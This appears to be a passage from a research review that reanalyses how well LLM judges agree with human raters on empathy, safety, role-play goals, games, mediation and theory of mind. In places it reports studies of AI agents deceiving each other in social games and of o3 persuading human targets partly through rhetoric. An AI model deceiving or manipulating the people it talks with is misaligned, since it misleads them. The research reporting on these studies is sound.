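| Understanding (affective) | 3.8 to 4.9 | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |

Empathy does about as well as guidance and informativeness on consistency, which ignores a constant offset. Its agreement ICCs are low because of the inflation. The case that empathy is less reliable therefore depends on the confidence intervals, which are wide. GPT-4o's interval runs from 0.33 to 0.89 for empathy and from 0.66 to 0.96 for informativeness, so the two overlap a good deal. Gemini's interval for informativeness is also wide, from 0.52 to 0.96.

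The spread of the experts' average ratings predicts the consistency ICC better than the paper's division into cognitive and affective attributes does. The four attributes with the widest spread (guidance, informativeness, helpfulness and empathy) have mean ICCs across judges between 0.83 and 0.89. Understanding, relevance and safety, which have a narrow spread, have mean ICCs between 0.45 and 0.71. Both sets include cognitive and affective attributes.

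Much of the spread in the experts' average scores comes from the human replies. The experts scored these at about 2.1 for guidance, 2.5 for informativeness and 2.8 for empathy, lower than any model's replies. Among the sources Claude judged, removing the human replies would cut the variance of the experts' averages by about 55% for informativeness and 70% for empathy. A judge could get a high ICC for empathy largely by rating the human replies as less warm than the chatbots', which is easier than ranking the chatbots against each other.

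This probably also explains why the intervals for empathy are so wide. Badawi and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping. They drew nine sources at random, with repeats allowed, recalculated the ICC, and repeated this 1,000 times. About 35% of the draws would contain no human replies, and the remaining sources have similar empathy scores. The intervals are also somewhat unstable. For Claude's empathy scores, the main table gives a lower limit of 0.43 and the appendix gives 0.58.

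The paper labels the reliability of each pairing of judge and attribute as good, moderate or poor. The labels follow only the width of the interval, although Badawi and colleagues say they also considered agreement and bias. GPT-4o's guidance scores are labelled "good" even though they are inflated by 0.77 points and have an agreement ICC of 0.48. Its relevance and empathy scores are both labelled "moderate", although their consistency ICCs are 0.53 and 0.84 respectively. The cut-offs divide the 28 observed widths into thirds, so about a third of the pairings would be labelled "good" however wide the intervals were.

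### Correlations on single replies

Scores for single replies avoid the problem of having only nine data points. The paper does not report correlations at that level, but it gives the means, standard deviations (SDs) and mean squared errors for roughly 8,930 replies per judge, from which the correlations follow:

Correlation = (expert SD² + judge SD² + bias² − mean squared error) / (2 × expert SD × judge SD)

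For Claude's empathy scores, the correlation with the experts' scores is (0.979² + 0.720² + 0.641² − 1.181) / (2 × 0.979 × 0.720), or 0.50. Across the four judges, the correlations are 0.47 to 0.50 for empathy and 0.54 to 0.62 for informativeness. The judges follow the experts a little more closely on informativeness, where the correlations are about 0.1 higher.

The average correlations are 0.59 for informativeness and 0.49 for empathy, a gap that noise in the experts' ratings could account for. If those ratings had a reliability of 0.8 on informativeness and 0.6 on empathy, correcting for noise would raise the correlations to 0.66 and 0.63. These reliabilities are invented, but without real ones nobody can rule out noise as the explanation.

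The results for the other attributes do not follow a split between information and emotion either. Helpfulness, an emotional attribute in this rubric, reaches 0.51 to 0.59, close to guidance at 0.53 to 0.61. Relevance is much lower, at 0.33 to 0.44, and so is understanding, at 0.33 to 0.47. If the judges were simply better at rating information, they should have done better on relevance, which measures only whether a reply stays on topic.

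### Safety scores near the ceiling

Badawi and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance may need expertise that current models lack. The low ICCs are poor evidence for this, because they come mostly from the narrow spread. For one judge and the experts, the consistency ICC is:

Consistency ICC = (variation between sources − leftover disagreement) / (variation between sources + leftover disagreement)

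Both terms are mean squares from an analysis of variance, and the leftover disagreement is what remains after removing any constant bias. Claude's leftover disagreement was lower on safety (0.012) than on informativeness (0.045), but its ICC was also lower (0.69 compared with 0.92) because the sources varied much less on safety (0.064 compared with 1.007). For all four judges, the leftover disagreement was smaller for safety and empathy than for informativeness.

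However, a judge can have a small leftover disagreement without being skilled. If o4-mini had given every reply a 5 for safety, the figure would have been about 0.023. Its actual figure was 0.018, and its average score was 4.97. Its scores thus contained little information about which sources the experts considered less safe, which is a good reason not to rely on it to rank systems on safety. These results don't show whether o4-mini would recognise dangerous advice, because the replies apparently contained little of it.

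The companion study has the same problem, with an average safety score of 4.89 out of 5. Its low scores are also hard to interpret. In one printed example, a model produced no reply and received 0 for every attribute, including safety, on a scale that starts at 1. Scores like that would increase the spread of the safety ratings without showing that anyone had received unsafe advice.

Badawi and colleagues also describe a "cognitive-affective gap" in the companion study, meaning that chatbots give sound information but respond less well to feelings. This claim depends heavily on how the attributes are grouped. Guidance, a cognitive attribute, has the lowest average, at 3.80. Interpretation, which the method section places in the affective group, averages 4.85. The three affective attributes together average 4.31, and the three cognitive ones average 4.27.

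### High agreement and low kappa in long conversations

The ceiling effect is easier to see in a study of longer conversations. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots remember and use what people have told them over months of emotional support, using 18 invented users with detailed histories. GPT-4o played the user in each new conversation, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on memory, personalization and emotional support.

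Chen and colleagues compared these ratings with human ratings on 30 sampled conversations, for two versions of a chatbot built on the model Mistral-24B. One version received the user's whole history, and the other received the four past sessions that seemed most relevant.

| Comparison of GPT-4o with human raters | Whole history | Selected sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 70% | 86.7% |
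| Average difference in points | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The judge did better on the second version by the first two measures but much worse by kappa. Chen and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the human ratings, which were mostly at the maximum. The judge's own scores for that version averaged 4.90 on each of the three qualities. When nearly every score is a 5, two raters will usually match, but most of those matches would be expected by chance.

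A judge that gave every conversation a 5 could have matched people's ratings about as often as this one did. Chen and colleagues therefore seem too generous in taking the high exact agreement as a sign that the judge captures meaningful distinctions. The kappa of 0.19 doesn't show that the judge is bad, either, because kappa is unstable when low scores are this rare. A better test would include more conversations that people rated poorly.

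The same study found higher kappas on informational tasks. When GPT-4o graded answers to questions about a user's past, its kappas with human raters were 0.72 and 0.69 for the two versions, and for summaries they were 0.78 and 0.60. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the higher kappas may not mean that information is easier to judge. GPT-4o had a reference answer to compare with each response, which it did not have for the support conversations. The answers also varied more in quality, with averages of 1.01 and 1.27 on a scale from 0 to 2.

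The conversation ratings do not isolate emotion either, because the reported kappas do not separate emotional support from memory and personalization. The emotional support criterion itself calls for empathy grounded in the user's own experiences, so a chatbot that forgets those experiences should lose points there too.

### Where judges and clinicians disagree

A ceiling cannot explain every low figure. *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used six language models to generate 6,000 dialogues between simulated therapists and clients. The therapists practise motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 of the dialogues on six qualities, and GPT-5-Nano rated them with the same rubric.

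The judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.33 for depth (psychological insight) and 0.36 for progress towards a resolution. The correlations for coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to the counselling method were all between -0.10 and 0.10. Meng and colleagues propose that judges can assess visible development in a conversation but miss subtler qualities. The result for coherence fits this explanation poorly, because coherence is the logical flow of the dialogue, which a reader can follow on the page.

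Empathy scores may also be crowded at the top of the scale. GPT-5-Nano gave its own dialogues an average of 4.90 for empathy, and a second judge, GLM-5, gave them 4.98. The experts gave dialogues from two other models, LLaMA and Phi, averages of 4.97 and 4.95. Scores this high vary little, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

The experts may also have had a different idea of empathy. In LLaMA's and Phi's dialogues, more than 90% of the therapists' questions were open ones, which invite the client to say more. In GPT-5-Nano's dialogues, only 7% were open, and the experts rated the therapists' empathy lower. Meng and colleagues note that motivational interviewing treats open questions as part of an accepting attitude, so clinicians might hear empathy in a question that contains no warm words. This is only a plausible hypothesis, because the comparison covers just six models, which differ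 in many other ways.

The judges sometimes score dialogues higher than the experts do and sometimes lower. The experts gave LLaMA's dialogues an average of 4.96 for depth, while GPT-5-Nano gave them 3.84. For naturalness, the experts gave GPT-5-Nano's own dialogues 3.20, and the judge gave them 4.39. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would make the error in the depth score worse.

The judge failed most clearly on adherence, where its correlation with the experts was near zero. The experts' weighted kappa was 0.79 on adherence, compared with 0.51 overall, so they largely agreed on which dialogues followed the method. Their scores must also have varied, because a kappa that high is very unlikely when nearly all scores are the same. Neither disagreement among the experts nor a narrow range of scores is therefore a good explanation for the judge's result. Changing the judge did not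 solve the problem, since GLM-5 reached 0.54 on progress but only 0.17 on adherence.

Adherence is closer to planning than to emotion or information, because a therapist who follows the method listens for whether the client is moving towards change or resisting it, and chooses a reflection or a question accordingly.

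## Role-played social goals: judge scores, human scores and game results

A counselling transcript does not state what the therapist was trying to do with each reply, which makes planning hard to judge. Role-play experiments avoid that problem by giving every speaker a written goal. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this work. Its judge, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, is long out of date, but later researchers still use the paper's scoring scheme and cite its agreement figures.

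### SOTOPIA's seven dimensions

SOTOPIA has 40 invented characters and 90 scenarios. Each character has a personality, an occupation, a secret and a goal that the other character cannot see. In one scenario, a seller offers a phone for $650. The buyer's private target is $454 and the seller's is $610. The two characters take turns speaking, gesturing or acting, for up to 20 turns. Language models played most of the characters, and people played some.

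Crowdworkers and GPT-4 then scored each character on seven dimensions, using the same instructions. The main text lists 200 conversations, while an appendix lists 222, 42 of them involving people. Each conversation was rated by two crowdworkers from a group of 43. The group was selected from 235 applicants partly because their ratings resembled the researchers' own, so the human scores are less independent of the researchers than an ordinary crowd's would be.

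| Dimension and scale | What it covers | Agreement between raters (kappa) | GPT-4 and raters, model-played (correlation) | GPT-4 and raters, human-played (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its goal | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Finances, −5 to 5 | Material gains and losses | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship, −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or suffered | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
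| Believability, 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules, −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge, 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secrets, −10 to 0 | Whether the character kept its secrets | 0.95 | 0.22 | Not reported |

The goal and secrets scores come closest to measuring planning. Despite its name, the knowledge score measures what a character learned rather than whether anyone spoke accurately, so its low correlation doesn't show that GPT-4 was bad at checking facts.

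When people played the characters, the correlations rose for goal and social rules and fell for the other four dimensions with reported figures, though the paper's text mentions only goal as an exception. Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 evaluates models better than it evaluates people. The evidence for this is thin, because all the human-played conversations came from the 20 hardest scenarios, so the effect of the players can't be separated from the effect of difficulty. The sample is also small, with at most 84 human-played characters in 42 conversations. With 84, the 95% confidence interval around the believability correlation of 0.27 would run from about 0.06 to 0.46, which includes the 0.45 for models. By the same rough calculation, only the fall in finances is clearly too large to be due to chance.

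Later work has relied on these figures to support the use of other judges. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), which trains agents for these role-plays, uses GPT-4o as its judge and cites the agreement that Zhou and colleagues found between human raters and the older GPT-4. Two alternative judges gave different absolute scores but also scored the paper's training method higher than the competing method. The paper acknowledges that nobody had compared those two judges with human raters on SOTOPIA.

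### When nearly every score is zero

GPT-4 agreed least with the raters on secrets, where the raters agreed most with each other. We would expect this if almost every character kept its secrets. On a scale from −10 to 0, the raters' average scores for three models were between −0.18 and −0.37 on secrets and between −0.36 and −0.67 on social rules.

The kappa in the table treats chance agreement as one in five, however often raters use each of the five score bands. Two raters who give nearly everyone a 0 therefore get a high kappa. (The paper also lists undefined "pairwise agreement" rates that order the dimensions quite differently, so the kappas need some caution.)

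A correlation can be low for the same reason that this kappa is high. Suppose the raters decide that 4 of 100 characters leaked a secret, and every leak gets the same score. If a judge flags two characters, one rightly and one wrongly, it agrees with the raters on 96 characters, but their correlation is only 0.34. If the judge had flagged two real leaks, the correlation would be 0.70. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), which tests whether judges can match database entries, describes a similar effect. The correlations between judges and people were 0.23 to 0.41 for true matches, all of which people scored high, and 0.78 to 0.87 for false matches.

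Some of these correlations changed sharply in another experiment, where Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a fuller description of what each range of scores meant. The correlation for goal stayed at 0.71, but the one for social rules went from 0.33 to −0.59, and the one for secrets fell from 0.22 to 0.03. When they tried Llama 2 as the judge, they couldn't calculate a correlation for social rules or secrets, most likely because it gave every character the same score. GPT-4 seems to have done the same with secrets in the human-played conversations, where its average was exactly 0.

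The narrow range does not fully explain GPT-4's disagreement with the raters. The raters' average penalties for breaking social rules were five to seven times as large as GPT-4's, although the two sets of averages cover different samples of conversations. When raters gave low scores for secrets or social rules, GPT-4 often gave a higher score than even the more generous rater. Zhou and colleagues call it "overly optimistic" on both. Such a judge could miss most of the serious breaches and still agree with people on most characters.

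### Games with a known winner

Games offer a firmer reference than crowdworkers' opinions because their rules decide who won. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten language models play 22 different games. In Werewolves, for example, villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves and vote them out. The models played 4,588 matches in total, and a judge, Qwen3.8-27B, read each full transcript and scored every player on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions.

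He and colleagues then compared 15,501 pairs of players who had finished the same competitive game with different results. The player with the better result had the higher average judge score in 92.5% of pairs, counting ties in the judge's scores as half. The judge's average scores for the ten models had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' win-loss ratings. Without the goal score, these figures fell to 81.0% and 0.95.

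These numbers overstate how well the judge evaluates the conversation because the transcript shows the result, as He and colleagues disclose. A reader who sees the villagers vote out the last werewolf can give them a high goal score without following the discussion. Leaving out the goal score does not solve this problem, since a judge that knows who won may also rate the winner as more believable or credit it with larger gains.

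The judge probably reached 81.0% by using something in the individual game, which could be the quality of play or the visible result, and not just by recognizing which model writes better. Always picking the higher-rated model would be right for only about 60% of pairs, by a rough calculation from the published win rates.

Luck is another reason to be suspicious of very high agreement. When He and colleagues replayed Survivor, a game of alliances and votes, with the same models in the same seats, the winner changed in 73% of cases. A judge that assessed only the quality of play should therefore often prefer a player who lost. But results can also depend heavily on what players say. In Werewolves, villagers played by GPT-5-mini won 96% of their games with discussion and 30% without it.

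The 0.98 for whole models is easier to achieve than the figure for pairs, because it averages over many games and the models differ widely, from GPT-5-mini to one with 1.7 billion parameters. The result supports using the judge to roughly rank very different models, provided its input shows who won.

### Secret-keeping and outside tests

The judge's secrets scores varied more than in SOTOPIA, with the ten models averaging from −0.8 to −2.0 over all 22 games. The scores also give more interesting evidence, because He and colleagues compared those from the six games in which some players have secret roles with tests taken outside the games.

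| Outside test | What it tests | Correlation with judged secret-keeping |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM | Knowing what people in a conversation know and believe | 0.67 |
| PrivacyLens | Recognizing when it is inappropriate to share private information | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge and reasoning | 0.10 |
| GPQA | General knowledge and reasoning | 0.09 |
| ConfAIde | Recognizing when it is inappropriate to share private information | −0.56 |

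ConfAIde is the exception, with a negative correlation. He and colleagues attribute this to a scoring rule that counts naming the person whose secret is at stake as a leak, even when the model is explaining how to protect that person. When they scored only the model's drafted reply, the correlation rose to 0.19, which is still low.

Simple checks for whether players had stated a secret word or location showed a similar pattern. They correlated 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM, 0.76 and 0.65 with PrivacyLens, and 0.34 to 0.51 with the two general tests. This makes it more likely that the judge's secrets score reflects secret-keeping and not just general ability. But with only ten models, the 95% interval around the 0.67 correlation is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

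These correlations suggest that models which do well on theory-of-mind questions also keep secrets better, and that the judge can tell which models those are. They don't show that the judge itself reasons well about beliefs, because many leaks are obvious. In Chameleon, one player does not know a secret word that the others share, and the others must prove that they know it without giving it away. In one game, GPT-5-mini's players hinted at rugby with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout". One of them then explained, in front of the player who didn't know the word, that all four clues pointed to rugby. A judge could catch that mistake by searching for "rugby".

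### What a goal score measures

SOTOPIA instructs the judge to restate a character's goal and then assess how far the character achieved it. In the phone sale, that mostly means comparing the agreed price with the buyer's $454 target. When GPT-4 played the buyer, it sometimes opened at exactly $454, so any concession took the price above its target. A human buyer opened at $400, which left room to compromise. These strategies affect the final price, but a judge can score that price correctly without noticing the opening bids.

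The raters also saw both characters' goals and backgrounds, so unlike the characters, they did not have to work out what each side wanted. Their guidelines allow some credit for effort towards an unmet goal, so the score does not measure results alone. Still, the judge's high correlation on goal scores mainly shows that it can recognize an outcome when it is told what to look for.

Poor play can also lead to a better result, and a judge that scores by results would then favour it. In the game Insider, players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, while one of them, the insider, already knows it and must steer the group without being caught. Only 16% of the questions from the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, got a yes, compared with 39% to 71% for the other models, so its insider usually had to name the word and gave itself away. Qwen3-1.7B's players caught the insider in 76% of the games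 in which someone found the word. GPT-5-mini's players did so in only 26%, because they had found the word together and nobody stood out.

In other games, whether a decision is good depends on how one describes the goal. In Bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split ten tokens, and if an offer is rejected, neither player gets any tokens that round. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76%. Accepting four tokens is sensible for a player who wants tokens, but it gives the opponent six, and the player with more tokens wins. To assess the decision, a judge has to compare it with the available alternatives. The judge cannot tell from the final count whether the player misunderstood the game or cared more about tokens than about winning.

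Secrets raise the same difficulty. In one SOTOPIA scenario, a prisoner must persuade another prisoner to confess. She opens by revealing a secret, that she once covered up a crime for her brother. The other prisoner praises her honesty but still refuses. A judge can easily record that the secret came out and that the other prisoner refused. Judging whether confiding was a reasonable way to win trust is harder, because it depends on what the other prisoner was likely to think. Persuasion tasks with hidden beliefs address that question more directly.

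### Satisfaction and agreement in simulated mediation

The distinction between a visible result and a hidden state of mind also appears in legal mediation. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models play the mediator and the parties in disputes based on 330 real Chinese civil cases. A model judge, DeepSeek-V3, rated how satisfied each party was, how far the parties had reached consensus, and how likely the dispute was to end in court. For each rating, a different group of three legal experts scored 50 cases. The table shows kappas for agreement between pairs of experts, between each judge and the experts' majority verdict, and between pairs of judges.

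| Rating | Pairs of experts | DeepSeek-V3 and experts | GPT-4o and experts | GLM-4-Plus and experts | Pairs of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.344 | 0.358 | 0.302 | 0.229 | 0.409 to 0.557 |
| Consensus | 0.529 | 0.519 | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.820 to 0.905 |
| Litigation risk | 0.613 | 0.672 | 0.704 | 0.681 | 0.679 to 0.765 |

DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the majority verdict about as closely as the experts agreed with one another. As in Kumar and colleagues' study, comparing the judge with a combined verdict slightly favours the judge. The experts hardly agreed on satisfaction, so the low figure for it is not evidence of a weakness specific to models.

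The wording of the ratings may explain the difference. A rating of very high litigation risk requires a complete breakdown in communication and a party saying outright that it will take legal action. Very high consensus requires clear agreement on the main issues. Both are usually visible in the transcript. For satisfaction, the judge must instead take the part of one disputant and report that person's true feelings. The prompt describes low satisfaction as outward acceptance with private regret, so the judge has to decide whether a party means what it says.

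One of the simulated disputes shows how difficult that can be. Zhang's sheep ate another villager's corn while a neighbour was herding them, and 34 of the sheep died over the next few days. Zhang demands 50,000 yuan and insists he cannot accept less, but by the end he calls the last offer "something I can live with". The settlement leaves him with 20,000 yuan of the loss, or 40%, although he had earlier offered to bear 15%. A rater could reasonably see strong consensus and little risk of a lawsuit, but could only guess how satisfied Zhang is. A language model played him, so there is no real person's answer to check the rating against.

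The judges agreed with each other much more than with the experts on consensus, and somewhat more on satisfaction. They may share reading habits that legal experts lack, such as taking polite words at face value, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. On litigation risk, the judges agreed with the experts nearly as well as with each other, which makes it the best supported of the three ratings. The figures cannot be used to rank these judges against SOTOPIA's, because these were compared with legal experts and SOTOPIA's with crowdworkers, a difference that mattered a great deal in Narayanan's comparison.

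### Judging moves and reasons

Judges can often identify what a speaker is doing in the middle of a conversation, as well as recognize the final result. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B labelled individual acts in 48 logs of social interactions in which AI agents deceive one another through words and behaviour. Its kappa with human labels was 0.709, compared with 0.792 between people. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors in Human Social Interaction* (2026) found that o4-mini agreed with five annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.546 for speakers' consistency and 0.586 for their collaborativeness. Deciding whether a lie was a good move is harder than labelling it, because the judge needs an idea of what the listener would otherwise have believed.

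*SocialArena* (2026) comes closer to testing the reasons behind a judge's verdict. Three experts annotated 152 examples from a test of social intelligence, giving a verdict and a critique for each. A person working alone matched the experts' verdict in 84% of cases and their critique in 76%. Every model judge fell well short of both figures.

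## Beliefs and intentions: what is known about judging theory of mind

Researchers have published many tests of whether language models can answer questions about a character's beliefs, and a few of whether models can plan what to say given someone's beliefs. There is very little evidence on whether models can judge how well another speaker planned what to say, which an LLM judge must do to score the planning dimension. In the earlier example, a model shows the first ability if it says that Leila thinks the deadline has passed. To plan, it would have to write Sam's message itself and put the new deadline before the advice about the form. To judge, it would have to read Sam's message and recognize that this order suited what Leila knew.

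### Answering questions and judging behaviour

Models can correctly infer what a character knows and still misjudge whether the character's behaviour was reasonable. *SimpleToM* (2024) gave models two-sentence stories with three questions each. In one story, quoted in *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions ask whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. Llama-3.1-405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o got more than 95% of the awareness questions right, but only 10% to 24.9% of the questions about whether the behaviour was reasonable.

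The models scored worse than guessing would have, so they must have made the same mistake repeatedly. Most likely they held Mary responsible for something only the reader knew. An LLM judge could easily make this error, because it often receives both speakers' private goals and information with the conversation. If the judge already knows about the new deadline, advice that never mentions it may look clear. The models in this test are about two years old, and newer ones may pass it.

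The ten models tested in *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) still had difficulty keeping track of who knows what. They labelled the beliefs of characters in 895 short stories. One label was whether a piece of information is private, shared or public, and the models got it right only 56% to 75% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the reference labels. It matched human labels 94% of the time on a small validation set, so a few of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the reference.

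Some models answered every question about a story correctly but also credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while the character was away. In the paper's illustration, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but then answers that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket, although Bob never saw her move it.

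Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, explain how right answers can coexist with such errors. A system can match people's answers without reasoning as they do. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot, and the robot would pass the mirror test for self-recognition without recognizing itself. Similarly, a system can predict where Bob will look using only the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. A judge that relied on such rules could agree with experts on ordinary conversations and fail on unusual ones.

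There is also no firm reference for checking judgments of intention, because a transcript doesn't show what the speaker intended. Sam's message would be the same whether he suggested the old tutor because he remembered that Leila was reluctant to ask her supervisor or because the tutor was the first person he thought of.

### A persuasion game with hidden beliefs

One way around this problem is a task that is hard to complete without finding out what the other person knows and wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) used such a task, a game called MindGames, in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* They define "planning theory of mind" as the ability to plan how to change another person's behavior by changing their mental states.

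In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the target doesn't know four of them. In one example, the persuader wants proposal A, while the target initially prefers C and likes safety, speed and trust. The persuader can win by disclosing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. If it discloses nothing, the target will stay with C, and if it discloses everything, the target will choose B because it also learns that B increases both speed and trust.

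The target is a computer program. GPT-4o classifies each of the persuader's messages as disclosing a fact or asking what the target knows or wants, and the program sends a scripted reply. The program answers questions truthfully but gives no other information, and it always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences and the facts it has. The persuader succeeds if the program chooses the persuader's proposal. The persuader can see the target's knowledge and preferences on the screen in the "revealed" condition, but has to ask about them in the "hidden" condition.

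Luck rarely produces a win. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two are fatal, and five make no difference. If a persuader discloses *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of success is:

P(success) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts. The bracket is the chance of disclosing both necessary facts among the seven that remain. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures. Moore and colleagues rounded this up to 10% as the baseline for their tests against the program.

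The 124 human participants won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed games, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of revealed games, but in hidden games it scored 11 points below people and not significantly above the baseline. Its main failing was disclosing facts before asking questions. Its first message contained 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. The language models asked about everything the target knew and wanted in at most 23% of games, while people did so in about 40%.

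When each turn offered an explicit choice between asking and disclosing, o1-preview won 80% of hidden games. Seeing an example of a successful game raised its success rate to 60%. Each variant had only 20 games, but the improvements are large, and they suggest that o1-preview had more difficulty deciding to ask than reasoning from the replies.

A year later, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran the game with o3, a later reasoning model, in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. o3 won 65% of revealed games and 6% of hidden ones. They acknowledge that the failure could also come from limits on memory or multi-step planning, or from the oddness of a partner who never volunteers anything. Both models are well behind current ones, so these scores are a poor guide to what models can do now.

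The transcripts show that counting questions can be a misleading way to judge planning. In hidden games, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 and disclosed 2.5. A judge that gave credit for asking questions would rate o3 fairly well, although o3 almost always lost. People also asked 3.4 questions per game in the revealed condition, when the answers were already on their screens.

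### Persuasion without a model of the listener

The 2026 study also replaced the program with human targets. In one experiment, the targets role-played preferences assigned by the researchers. In another, they acted on their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
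| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

When persuading people, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, even when it could not see the target's knowledge and preferences. When this information was hidden and targets had assigned preferences, o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game.

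Moore and colleagues then worked out what the program would have chosen if it had received the same facts as each human target. In the hidden games with assigned preferences, the facts would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was a human or o3. Most of the successes must therefore be due to something other than a well-chosen set of facts.

Part of the persuaders' success was probably due to rhetoric. In one conversation, o3 tried to change what the target valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. But part of it may have been due to human cooperation. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its original choice, whereas a person could choose the one the persuader wanted without losing anything. In 20% of games with assigned preferences, the target and the program made different choices that were equally good on the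 available information. In another 19%, the target's choice was better for the target than the program's. The 2% figure is good evidence that persuaders succeeded without the precise planning that the game was built to detect, but it doesn't show that they manipulated anyone.

The results for people with their own preferences are the least certain. The 94% is 17 of 18 games. The researchers excluded 224 of 422 games because the target's first choice did not match the preferences estimated from the survey. With looser exclusions, o3 still did better than people in the revealed condition, but it no longer did significantly better in revealed games than in hidden ones.

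A judge that sees only the target's final choice cannot tell whether the persuader understood the target, used arguments that work on most people or was lucky. Judging secret-keeping in games by outcome has the same problem, since a player can keep a secret by saying very little. A judge that reads the whole transcript can check whether the persuader learned what the target wanted before choosing its facts, and whether it held back the facts that favoured B. To do this fairly, the judge has to consider only what the persuader knew at each point, even if the judge's prompt lists the target's preferences. Neither MindGames study tested a judge on this.

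Researchers often use the outcomes of conversations as evidence of theory of mind. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) trained role-playing agents to take mental states into account and had model judges score their conversations. The training raised goal scores by 1.06 to 1.53 points and relationship scores by 1.58 to 2.94 points. People found 93.3% of the main judge's reasoning valid, which supports using the scores to measure how the conversations went. But the judges did not score whether the agents had understood their partners' mental states correctly, and a friendlier manner could also have raised the relationship scores.

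### Annotating beliefs and attitudes

Annotation comes closer to judging, because the model has to infer what speakers believe in a conversation it didn't take part in. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) used recordings of pairs of people doing a search task. A searcher moved through a building while a director, who had an incomplete map, gave instructions over an audio link. For each of 1,142 utterances in six dialogues, annotators recorded what both speakers believed, what they were trying to do and what they had agreed to do.

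Three language models and a pair of people annotated the dialogues from the transcripts alone. People who could also watch video of the search produced the reference annotations. Model judges then listed the discrepancies between each set and the reference. Over the six dialogues, the judges reported more discrepancies in the pair's annotations than in those from o3-mini or Gemma, which would suggest that these two models did better than the pair.

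The researchers checked the judges' reports for the first dialogue only, and what they found casts doubt on that result. The last column of the table shows how many of the reported discrepancies were real.

| Annotator | Judge | Discrepancies reported | Real discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 98 (52%) |
| Gemma | Gemma | 186 | 147 (79%) |
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 177 | 155 (88%) |
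| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 (73%) |

By the judges' count, people did about as well as Gemma and o3-mini on this dialogue. When the false reports are excluded, people made the fewest errors. Claude was wrong about nearly half of the discrepancies it reported in the human annotations, compared with about a quarter of those it reported in its own annotations. This could mean a model misreads people's descriptions of beliefs more often than its own, but one dialogue is not enough to establish that. The check also leaves out discrepancies the judges missed.

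One of the study's error categories is also a poor fit for theory of mind. It covers cases in which the searcher and the director hold opposing beliefs about the same thing. If the searcher knows that the green box is in room 3 and the director thinks it is in room 2, an accurate annotation should record both beliefs.

Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *PROMEDIATE*, simulated negotiations among several parties, with an AI mediator that could step in. They had GPT-4.1 track each party's attitude to each topic using only what the party said. The study left out hidden beliefs, partly because someone's private views can differ from the attitude that others perceive. Three annotators checked 200 of the extracted attitudes, accepting 83.5% as correct, rejecting 11% and remaining unsure about 5.5%. The errors were mostly attitudes that the model had made up.

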